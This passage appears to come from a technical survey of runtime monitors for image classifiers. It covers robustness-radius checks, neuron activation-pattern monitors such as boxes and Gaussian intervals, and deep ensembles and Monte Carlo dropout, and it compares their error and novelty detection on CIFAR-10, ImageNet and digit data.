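Results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the main network classified only 73.66 percent correctly. The average provable radius was 0.0017 for correct outputs and 0.0009 for errors, both less than half a grey level. Images from the single-step attacks averaged 0.0016 and 0.0017, so the check could hardly distinguish them from correct outputs. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the network's low accuracy. A loose proof method may also have contributed, but they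 had no exact radii to check this against.

Correct outputs had a larger average radius than errors on all 34 networks in the study, though each average covers only ten images. The study excluded inputs outside the network's classes, so it did not test novelty. Its results give no reason to expect that a digit network with this check would reject a picture of a shoe.

### Larger networks

A monitor for a large network can estimate the radius with an attack instead of proving it. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, moved each image in the direction that most quickly weakened the prediction and searched for the smallest step that changed the class. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 97.5 percent accuracy, a randomly chosen error had a smaller estimated radius than a randomly chosen correct output 92.6 percent of the time. The error had lower softmax confidence in 89.8 percent of such pairs. Radii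 can therefore separate errors from correct outputs on these photographs if the network is accurate enough.

The radius lost its advantage over confidence on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where it ordered 84.7 percent of pairs correctly and confidence ordered 86.8 percent. To catch 95 percent of the errors, the radius check would have to reject 53 percent of the correct outputs, compared with 47 percent for a confidence threshold. The radius did worse even though Yan and Weng had designed the training method to move correctly classified training images away from the boundary and misclassified ones towards it.

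Larger radii do not necessarily make errors easier to find. In one experiment, adversarial training (training on images that an attack has altered) raised the median radius of correct outputs from 0.0009 to 0.0033. But it also roughly tripled the median radius of errors, and the share of correctly ordered pairs stayed at about 82 or 83 percent. On a different network, however, the same kind of training raised that share from 92.6 to 95.5 percent.

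### Stable wrong answers

*When to Trust AI* (2023) defines local robustness for an image with a known label, but a runtime monitor has only the network's prediction. If that prediction is wrong, a robustness certificate proves that the network would make the same wrong prediction after small changes to the image.

A network that returns "car" for every image has an infinite robustness radius at every input, so it passes every robustness check. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that only such a constant classifier can guarantee a minimum radius at every possible input, so it proposes measuring astuteness, the share of inputs on which a classifier is both correct and robust. Developers can estimate astuteness before release, when they have labels, but a monitor cannot test for it at runtime because it has none.

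Stable errors can have ordinary causes. If the training set labels one design of 80 km/h sign as 60, the network may learn the wrong label as firmly as a right one. Such errors also occur on easy images, as in the digit network that Tobler and colleagues certified. Its answers were certified on 95.7 percent of images, but its verified robust accuracy, the share both certified and correct, was 95.4 percent. About 30 wrong answers therefore had valid certificates, out of about 160 errors in total, so the check missed roughly one error in five. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) reports the same problem in models that decode signals from the nervous system, where a model can pass certification and still fail at its task.

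A small radius does not prove an error either. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that an input near the decision boundary may lie on either side of it. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in that study classified 92.2 percent of images correctly, but withstood attacks of up to 8/255 on only 67.7 percent. Even an exact robustness check at that radius would reject more than a quarter of the network's correct outputs. Stability is therefore only a statistical sign of correctness. The same is true when the test perturbs the model instead of the input, as in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026).

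### When the check only repeats the logit margin

If one Lipschitz constant L covers all pairs of classes, the Lipschitz test is a threshold on the logit margin. It adds a guarantee about small changes, but it ranks images in the same order as the margin, so it catches the same errors at any given false alarm rate.

When each pair of classes has its own constant, an image with a larger margin can have a smaller certified radius. Suppose the top class for one image leads its closest rival by 4 and the constant for that pair is 8, while for another image the lead is 5 and the constant is 20. The first image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the second only 0.25. The radius still depends only on the logits, so two images with identical logits always get the same certified radius.

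A local bound adds information the logits don't contain, namely how steeply they change around this image. Suppose two images both have a margin of 3. If the margin can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance around the first and at most 15 around the second, the certified radii are 0.6 and 0.2.

Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a margin threshold can reproduce an exact robustness check at every perturbation size only if margins and radii rank all inputs in the same order. They then compared the two rankings on 32 adversarially trained networks, using an attack to estimate the radii. Margins and radii ranked roughly 84 to 93 percent of image pairs the same way on 30 of the networks, but only about 64 and 72 percent on the other two.

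A global Lipschitz constant does not rule out such disagreements, because it only limits the margin to at most L times the radius. With L = 12, an image with a radius of 0.2 can have a margin of 2 while an image with a radius of 0.5 has a margin of 1. Local bounds are most useful on networks like the two exceptions, because on the other 30 the margin gives nearly the same ranking with no extra computation.

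A more accurate radius may not catch more errors, as the ImageNet result shows. Liu and colleagues did not compare their check with a margin threshold, so their 75 percent may be no better than the logits alone would have achieved.

### Why novel inputs can pass

The point (2, 9) in the earlier example had a large radius even though it was far from both classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that deep networks built from ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, behave similarly in almost every direction.

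As long as the same neurons stay at zero, such a network is a linear function plus a constant. The possible combinations of zero and non-zero neurons divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor β moves it along a straight line away from the origin. This line cannot leave a convex region and return, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one.

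In that final region, each logit changes at a constant rate as β grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 100 percent. The robustness radius also grows without limit, because it is at least the logit margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the margin in the final region is 3β − 2 and the Lipschitz constant is 12. A check with ε = 0.3 requires a margin above 3.6, so it accepts every input with β above about 1.9. At β = 10, the margin is 28 and the certified radius is 2.3. As β grows, the input moves further from the training data but its margin increases, so the check continues to accept it.

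The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have an upper limit and an image that already contains a pure white pixel cannot be scaled up. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, but their experiments show that the limit gives little protection. They multiplied images of random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9 percent confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, which at that factor sets most of them to full brightness. The network still had more than 95 percent confidence on 99.9 percent of these images. The experiment measured confidence, not radii, but it shows that large margins far from the training data can occur among valid images.

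### Real novel images

Noise is an artificial test. Real novel images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than familiar ones, but the two groups overlap widely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) reports that, for a small digit classifier, the average distance to the boundary was 5.86 for digits and 4.77 for clothing, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.82. If both sets of distances are roughly normal, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of the digits would also accept nearly half of the clothing.

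That experiment and the next two measure distance between features rather than images, which is much easier because the final layer's boundaries are flat. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, found an effect in real images that resembles the scaling argument. Features further from the average of the training features also tended to be further from the boundaries. The most unusual novel images could therefore be as far from a boundary as ordinary familiar ones.

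Their remedy is to divide the boundary distance by the distance from the training average. This separates the two groups better, but the result no longer measures robustness alone. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the detector still accepted 31 percent of images from four other collections.

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, replaced the formula for boundary distance with a search for the nearest training example of each other class. At the same setting, their detector accepted 26 percent of novel images on average, with 6 percent for photographs of house numbers and 49 percent for photographs of places. When they trained a network on the digits 0 to 5, the detector accepted 44 percent of the digits 6 to 9, so it is particularly weak on new classes that resemble the old ones.

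Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed the pixels themselves, which comes closer to a robustness check. They searched near each image for the lowest softmax confidence and used that as the score. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the average share of novel images accepted from 37 to 31 percent, again with 95 percent of familiar images accepted, but the share rose from 24 to 29 percent when the novel images were handwritten digits. On a network trained to withstand altered images, the average fell from 33 to 26 percent, and a more elaborate confidence score lowered it to 20 percent.

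A check that relies on small changes to the input therefore catches some novel inputs but would still accept many others. Training the network to be robust around its training images does not guarantee protection against novel inputs either. *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020) found that novel images lie much further from the training images than adversarial examples do, so most fall outside the distances that such training covers.

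### Adversarial inputs near and far from the boundary

A robustness check works best against attacks that stop as soon as the class changes, because they leave the image just across the decision boundary. On the larger digit network that Liu and colleagues tested, images from the two smallest-change attacks had average provable radii of 0.002 and 0.001, compared with 0.0175 for correct outputs. The threshold of 0.01 rejected all of these attack images. The cruder single-step attack of size 0.1 moved images further past the boundary, to an average radius of 0.0055, and 5 percent of them passed the check.

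An attacker who knows about the check may be able to pass it by changing the image more. Suppose all images within r of the original get one class, and the altered image passes only if all images within ε of it share its different class. These two neighbourhoods cannot overlap, so the attacker must change the image by at least r + ε. Without the check, a change just over r could be enough. With r = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the smallest possible change rises from about 5 grey levels to about 8, which may still be hard to see. The check forces attackers to make larger changes, but it cannot rule out attacks unless something else limits their size.

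Hein and colleagues tested an attack that continued past the decision boundary, altering CIFAR-10 images in 80 steps by up to 0.1 per pixel value. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images also accepted practically all of the altered ones. Hein and colleagues did not measure robustness radii, but a threshold on the logit margin would probably accept the altered images too.

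Liu and colleagues also worried about informed attackers and proposed a second test, which checks whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. But their combined rule accepts any input that passes either test, so an adversarial image with a large enough radius would get through regardless of the second test's result.

### Retraining the network

A threshold that suits one network may be useless on another. The most accurate digit network that Liu and colleagues trained (99.11 percent) had an average provable radius of only 0.0037 on correct outputs. The threshold of 0.01 would reject most of those correct outputs.

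Networks with the same design and training data can differ widely in certified robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten digit-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. All reached about 99.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then used α,β-CROWN to check 100 images on each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

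At an ℓ∞ size of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3 percent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks. Nearly all the predictions were correct, so almost every image without a certificate would be a false alarm. A monitor with this fixed threshold would have an average false alarm rate of about 46 percent, and networks one standard deviation from that average would have rates of about 17 and 75 percent.

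The differences in typical radius may be much smaller than these figures suggest. The average certified share fell from 82 percent at a size of 0.006 to 22 percent at 0.008, so many images must have radii between these two sizes. If a new seed makes all radii slightly smaller, a large share of images can drop below a threshold of 0.007. A threshold carried over from the previous version could therefore cause many false alarms after a routine retraining, even if accuracy has not changed. A designer can largely avoid this by setting each trained network's threshold from its own radii on correctly classified images.

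Training several networks and keeping the one with the most certificates is a less reliable solution. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and compared the number of certificates each network received on the two halves. For digits, networks with more certificates on one half also had more on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For images of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at one of the sizes tested. A network that seems unusually robust on one set of images may therefore be only average on another.

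## Monitors of neuron activation patterns

A robustness check does not use the training data, which is one reason it can accept a novel image. An activation-pattern monitor compares the values an input produces inside the network with those the training images produced, and rejects the input if no training image produced similar enough values.

The designer adds the monitor to a trained network without changing the network. They choose a layer, usually one near the output, where images of the same class tend to produce similar values. They run the training images through the network, record the layer's values for each class (usually leaving out images that the network misclassified), and condense them into a store for each class. At runtime, the monitor reads the layer's values for the new input and looks them up in the store for the predicted class. If the store does not cover them, the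 monitor rejects the output. The lookup is the only extra work, because the network computes these values anyway.

### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron's value was above zero, so a layer of 40 neurons gives a pattern of 40 ones and zeros. About a trillion such patterns are possible, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. A new image may well therefore have an unrecorded pattern even when the network classifies it correctly.

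The monitor therefore needs to accept patterns that differ slightly from a stored one. Its tolerance is the maximum Hamming distance it allows, which is the number of neurons on which two patterns differ. With a tolerance of one, the stored pattern 001 also covers 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and a tolerance of two, each stored pattern covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns. Instead of listing them all, the monitor stores them in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one neuron after another and merges branches that patterns share. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram covers.

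The first test used a digit classifier with 98.81 percent accuracy. The numbers below follow from the published percentages and assume the usual 10,000 test images, of which the network misclassified 119.

| Tolerance | Images rejected | Errors among them | Error recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

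The designers advise raising the tolerance on labelled validation images until a rejected image is likely to be misclassified. By that measure a tolerance of two is the best of the three, since 32 percent of the images it rejects are misclassified, compared with 11 percent at zero. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors. On a digit network of similar accuracy, the robustness check by Liu, Chen and colleagues caught 66 percent of errors at a false alarm rate of 2 percent. The networks differed, but the gap is plausible, since such errors tend to lie near the decision boundary rather than far from the training data.

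A higher tolerance did much less damage in the second test, on stop signs. If the sample was 240 images, which fits the percentages, raising the tolerance from zero to three cut the rejections from 79 to 11, while the errors among them fell only from 8 to 6. This monitor covered only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, chosen for their influence on the class score, because decision diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a later version without this limit, which stores the patterns in plain arrays and compares them all at once on a graphics processor.

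An on/off pattern doesn't record how large a value is. In the scaling argument by Hein and colleagues, the pattern therefore stops changing once the input is scaled up far enough, and a monitor that accepts the input at that point will accept it at any larger scale. A monitor that stores actual values doesn't have this weakness, because the logit margin can grow without limit only if some feature does too, and that feature eventually leaves any fixed range.

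### Boxes

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. A single box per class can contain a lot of empty space, so the method first divides each class into clusters of similar images and gives each cluster its own box.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives a small example in which the monitor watches two neurons. These neurons are also the network's two outputs, so the network predicts class 1 when the first value is higher. Four training images of class 1 produce the values (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71).

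A single box around the activations of all four training images spans 0.078 to 0.79 on the first neuron and 0.062 to 0.71 on the second. A new image with activations (0.58, 0.56) falls inside this box, so the monitor accepts it. But the training images form two tight pairs, and each pair can have its own box. The first box spans 0.078 to 0.222 on the first neuron and 0.062 to 0.162 on the second, and the second box spans 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.71. The new image falls outside both, so a monitor with these two boxes rejects it. The two small boxes together cover about 5 percent of the large box's area.

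Wu and colleagues also built boxes from the training images that the network misclassified. In the example, two images of class 2 give (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), and the network puts both in class 1. If a new point lies in both a box of correct outputs and a box of errors, the monitor returns "uncertain". At (0.34, 0.33), the monitor would return "uncertain" with the large box but reject the point with the two small boxes. If the monitor often returns "uncertain", either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate the classes well.

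To measure coarseness, they divided the large box into equal cells and counted the cells that the small boxes touch. This grid is the "resolution" in the paper's title. With four training images, the grid is four by four, and the small boxes touch two of its 16 cells. A designer can watch the share of touched cells fall as the number of clusters rises.

Monitoring with boxes is fast. On the digit data, Henzinger and colleagues needed about 159 seconds to find the clusters and 8 seconds to build the boxes, and then checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds while monitoring four layers. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds with one layer. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add limits on pairs of neurons, but these took 121 seconds, and boxes on four layers caught more novel digits with fewer false alarms.

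Cheng and colleagues explain that a verifier can also start from the box formed by these limits and prove that no values inside it lead to an unsafe output. This is far easier than starting from the pixels, because the verifier only has to analyse the layers after the monitored one. The proof holds only while the values stay in the box, which the monitor checks on every input.

An alarm means only that the neuron values lie outside every box for the predicted class, and so differ from those of all the images used to build the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues proved that a monitor never rejects a correct output if its boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. But nobody can check convergence against images the system has not yet processed. When the researchers also used the test images to build the boxes, detection hardly changed and the false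 alarms disappeared. The false alarms had to disappear, because a box always accepts the images used to build it.

### Why one neuron should not decide

More clusters leave less empty space but cause more false alarms, because each box summarises fewer images. Suppose a box summarises n images and a new image of the same kind arrives. Its value on a given neuron is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls outside the box's range with probability 2/(n + 1). If 40 neurons varied independently, about 1.3 percent of new images would fall outside a box built from 6,000 images, and about 33 percent would fall outside one built from 200. Real neurons tend to vary together, so the true rates are probably lower, but they still rise as the number of images per box falls.

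In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's training values for each class. Their monitor accepts a neuron's value if it is within two standard deviations of the mean, and rejects an input if too many neurons are out of range. If the values are normally distributed, about 95 percent of familiar ones fall within range. With 40 independent neurons, all would be in range for only 13 percent of familiar images, so a monitor that required this would reject the other 87 percent. A monitor that tolerated up to five neurons out of range would reject only about 1.4 percent.

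They set the number of votes so that the interval monitor's false alarms matched the box monitor's, then compared how many novel images each detected. The interval monitor mostly matched or outperformed the box monitor, with a clear advantage on CIFAR-10, but both sometimes detected few novel images or raised many false alarms.

The intervals also have weaknesses. In the two-neuron example, a single normal curve has to span both pairs, so the intervals run from −0.16 to 1.05 and from −0.17 to 0.94 and accept (0.58, 0.56). Histograms published by Hashemi and colleagues also show that some neurons' values don't fit a normal curve well. Cheng and colleagues suggest using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that at least 75 percent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so the designer would need wider intervals to guarantee the same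 coverage. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) applies activation monitoring to object detectors, and *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the intervals with boxes.

### Cheng's robust construction

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, addresses false alarms caused by small input changes, such as slight changes in daylight. For each training image, his method uses bound propagation to compute the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron could take if every input value changed by up to Δ, then stores this whole range instead of the single recorded value. If a training image puts a neuron at 0.69 and the permitted changes could move it between 0.60 and 0.78,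 the box has to include both ends. In an on/off store, a neuron that the changes could switch on or off counts as "don't care", and the monitor accepts either state.

The construction guarantees that an input triggers no alarm if its pixel values are all within Δ of those in a training image. The designer can apply Δ to the values at an earlier layer instead of to the pixels.

This guarantee covers only the monitor's stability, so the network's output may change within Δ and the monitor will still accept the input. An attacker who flips the class of a training image with a change of no more than Δ will therefore get past this monitor, but not past an exact robustness check for changes of up to Δ. The proof also assumes one store for all the training data. With a separate store for each class, a changed prediction would make the monitor use a different store, so the guarantee would hold only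 where a robustness certificate ruled out a change of class.

Cheng tested the method on a laboratory race track, with a network that turns camera images into waypoints for a vehicle. The best standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62 percent of ordinary inputs. The robust version cut this by 80 percent, to 0.125 percent, and detected departures from the training conditions, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, at roughly the same rate. At ten frames per second, false alarms would fall from about 220 an hour to 45.

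The paper calls this a preliminary evaluation and gives no detection rates, so it's hard to judge how close "roughly the same" is. Some of the other monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning. Loose bounds are one possible cause. Cheng used plain intervals, and every overestimate makes the store accept more patterns.

### From a verdict to a score

A box monitor treats a value just outside its limits like one far outside. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes/no result with a score. One version counts how many monitored values fall outside a cluster's limits, and the other adds up how far outside they fall. The monitor computes the score for every cluster of the predicted class and keeps the lowest.

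In the two-neuron example, the point (0.58, 0.56) lies outside the nearer box on both neurons, by 0.11 and 0.05, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.16. The point (0.74, 0.58) lies outside on only one neuron, by 0.03, so its count is 1 and its distance is 0.03. With these values, a designer can reject the first point and accept the second.

When the network gives significant probability to several classes, the monitor can average their scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities. If one class has probability 0.6 and score 4, and another has probability 0.4 and score 10, the weighted average is 6.4.

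The method also monitors earlier layers, where each filter produces a map of values across the image. For each map, the monitor records the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions that are on. These numbers change little when an object moves within the image. To keep clustering manageable, Yahiaoui and colleagues grouped images only by the shares, then built boxes from all the numbers. They set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of images in the class. For CIFAR-100, which has 500 small training photographs in each of 100 classes, this gives 22 clusters of about 23 images. By the ranking argument above, a familiar image would then exceed its limits on about 40 of every 500 monitored values. A yes/no monitor would therefore reject almost everything, but a score can allow for these routine misses.

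The evaluation uses OpenOOD, a standard set of novelty benchmarks. The table shows results for the distance version with averaging over classes and, in each case, for the best of the eleven other methods in the main comparison. Each result is the chance, in percent, that a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50. "Far" images look very different from the training data, such as textures or handwritten digits, while "near" images come from similar photograph collections.

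| Training data | Far: box score | Far: best other | Near: box score | Near: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6 | 82.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 95.1 | 94.0 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95.1 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |

On two vision transformers, the counting version with averaging scored 82.3 and 83.0 for near images, while the best other methods scored 80.1 and 79.0. Scoring the whole CIFAR-100 test set added only 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds the network needed.

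In the same results, a monitor set to catch 95 percent of near images would also raise false alarms on 34 percent of familiar images for CIFAR-10 and 68 percent for ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The benchmark tests only novelty detection, so it doesn't measure how many of the network's errors on familiar images the score would catch.

Monitors can also produce a graded result without boxes. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) scores how well the training data covered each neuron's state, taking into account how much the neuron influences the output. This method beat 21 earlier ones on three benchmarks.

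### Layer, clusters and tolerance

Monitoring later layers usually works better, but not for every kind of novelty. Hashemi and colleagues left some digits out of training and treated them as novel. Their monitor detected 45 percent of these digits using the fifth of eight layers and 74 percent using the last. Using the last three layers together raised detection to 80 percent, but also raised the share of alarms caused by familiar images from 6.4 to 7.5 percent.

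On CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding earlier layers to the last features raised the result for far images from 83.5 to about 90 but lowered it for near ones from 79.6 to 76.2. This makes sense because early layers respond to edges and textures, which differ between a photograph and a handwritten digit but not between two kinds of animal. Wu and colleagues got the best results from the output layer on digits and from the fourth-last layer on clothing. They concluded that no general rule predicts the best layer, so a designer has to test several.

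The best number of clusters depends on how much data each class has. More clusters helped on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, but slightly hurt detection of near images on CIFAR-100, where the limits are calculated from far fewer images. Wu and colleagues recommend choosing the number separately for each class. In their digit test, the number of clusters made little difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9 but mattered for other digits.

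A designer can also enlarge the boxes after building them. In one test on digits, Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge them by 9 percent to remove all false alarms. For traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10 percent. Rare signs need a margin most, but the right amount may be hard to find because they have the fewest images for setting it.

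### Outliers and ordinary values

The most extreme images in a cluster set the limits of its box. If one more training image of class 1, perhaps a badly lit one, gave (0.5, 0.5) in the two-neuron example, it would join the second pair. That pair's box would then start at 0.5 on both neurons, have six times its former area, and accept (0.58, 0.56), which the monitor previously rejected. With thousands of images per class and hundreds of neurons, a few such images can stretch many limits. A single image has less effect on means and standard deviations, and using more clusters can confine an outlier to a small box of its own.

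A box also doesn't capture how neurons vary together. In the example, the two values rise and fall together, yet the large box accepts (0.75, 0.1), a combination unlike any in training. Cheng and colleagues point out the same weakness in any monitor that checks each neuron separately. Clustering excludes some of these combinations, but not those inside a single cluster's box.

Near-boundary inputs are a more basic problem because their neuron values can be ordinary. One test input in the example gives (0.14, 0.13), which is well inside the first small box, so the monitor accepts it. But the two neurons are the network's outputs, so the logit margin is only 0.01. The familiar pickup that could pass for a car or a truck may be such a case. Tighter boxes would not reliably help, since training images of the same kind keep that region inside the store.

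## Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An uncertainty monitor can catch the ambiguous pickup that a box monitor accepts. It averages the class probabilities from several versions of the model and rejects the output if the average is too uncertain or their predictions differ too much. The versions can be separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or repeated runs of one network with random neurons switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

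### Making several predictions

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training about five networks of the same design on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and receives the training images in a different random order, which was enough to make the networks differ usefully. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, made the results worse, probably because such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct images.

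Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random share of the neurons to zero at each step, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers normally turn it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on at runtime. The monitor runs the image through the network several times, with different neurons off each time, and averages the results. This requires no changes to the trained network.

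Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates a form of Bayesian inference, which weights many possible parameter settings by how well they explain the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation when developers choose the dropout rate without using the data, because a Bayesian answer has to depend on the data. They found it more plausible to treat dropout as an ensemble whose members share parameters. This view suggests a weakness, since the members are all variations on one trained solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different ones.

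Because Monte Carlo dropout switches off neurons at random, the same frame can get two different scores, and an input near the threshold may pass once and fail the next time. Using more runs per frame reduces this noise, and switching off the same sets of neurons for every frame removes it.

### Training, memory and runs per frame

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods' resource requirements for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using four versions of the model for each method.

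| Method | Training time | Stored parameters | Runs per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 15 minutes | 11.2 million | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18 minutes | 11.2 million | 4 |
| Deep ensemble | 75 minutes | 44.7 million | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble (shared weights) | 61 minutes | 11.2 million | 4, in one batch |

A deep ensemble multiplies the amount of training, the memory and the number of runs per frame by the number of members. Dropout avoids the extra training and memory but still needs several runs per frame. At ten frames per second, five runs per frame make fifty runs per second. The runs don't depend on one another, so a processor with spare capacity can do them at the same time. A designer can also apply dropout only just before the final layer, so that the rest of the network runs only once per frame.

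BatchEnsemble saves memory by storing one weight matrix per layer and giving each member two short lists of numbers that rescale its rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need four million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000. But Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members were almost identical. Their average disagreement on CIFAR-10 test images was 0.002, compared with 0.022 for dropout and 0.037 for a deep ensemble. The BatchEnsemble was hardly more accurate or better calibrated than a single network. BatchEnsemble's developers had reported better results, but with larger networks and longer training.

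Other designs share weights differently. A shallow ensemble uses one network with several output layers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods and found that shallow ensembles were better at recognising corrupted photographs than any other method that produces a spread of predictions. *ST-LoRA* (2026) builds an ensemble for agricultural images from low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a shared network.

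Single-pass methods estimate uncertainty from one run of the network. A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how far each layer can stretch its input and uses an output layer whose uncertainty grows as the features move away from those seen in training. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, combines the same limit with a density estimate.

### Splitting the entropy

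Suppose there are M members and member m gives class c the probability pₘ(c). The ensemble's prediction is the average, p̄(c) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(c). The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c).

It is 0 bits if one class has all the probability and 1 bit if two classes have half each. The total entropy is the entropy of the average prediction. Writing the average out once gives

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log₂ p̄(c).

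The logarithm can be written as log₂ p̄(c) = log₂ pₘ(c) − log₂ (pₘ(c)/p̄(c)). Substituting this splits the total into two terms:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log₂ (pₘ(c)/p̄(c)).

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the average entropy of its members plus their disagreement, so a monitor can compute the disagreement by subtracting the average member entropy from the total. The disagreement, also called mutual information or Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give the same probabilities.

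The table applies the split to three members and two classes.

| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50, 50/50, 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99/1, 1/99, 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 99/1, 99/1, 99/1 on a novel input | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two sets of predictions both average to 50/50, so their total entropy is 1 bit. In the first set, every member predicts 50/50. In the second, two members predict opposite classes with 99% probability, and the third predicts 50/50. A 99/1 prediction has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so the average member entropy is (0.081 + 0.081 + 1)/3 = 0.387 bits. The remaining 0.613 bits come from disagreement between members.

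The novel input in the last row could be a dog, shown to networks trained only on cars and trucks. All three quantities are the same as for an easy picture of a car, so no threshold on them could reject the dog and accept the car. This happens with real networks too. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed digit classifiers images from an unrelated collection, and most of the methods they tested gave confident predictions. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Zamyatin and colleagues, with the confidence threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, a deep ensemble also accepted 20 percent of house-number photographs, while dropout and a single network each accepted 32 percent.

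A similar split works for a steering angle if each member predicts both an angle and a variance. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their angles. If three members predict 1, 2 and 6 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the angles have a variance of 4.7 and the total is 5.7. The spread can differ from frame to frame, so this monitor can accept some steering angles and reject others, unlike the Lipschitz test, which accepts either all of them or none.

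### What each quantity responds to

Average member entropy is high when individual members cannot clearly separate the classes, as with the ambiguous pickup, so it mainly tracks closeness to the decision boundary. Disagreement is high when the training data are consistent with several answers, which is often true of novel inputs. But members also place the boundary in slightly different positions, so disagreement also rises for familiar inputs near it.

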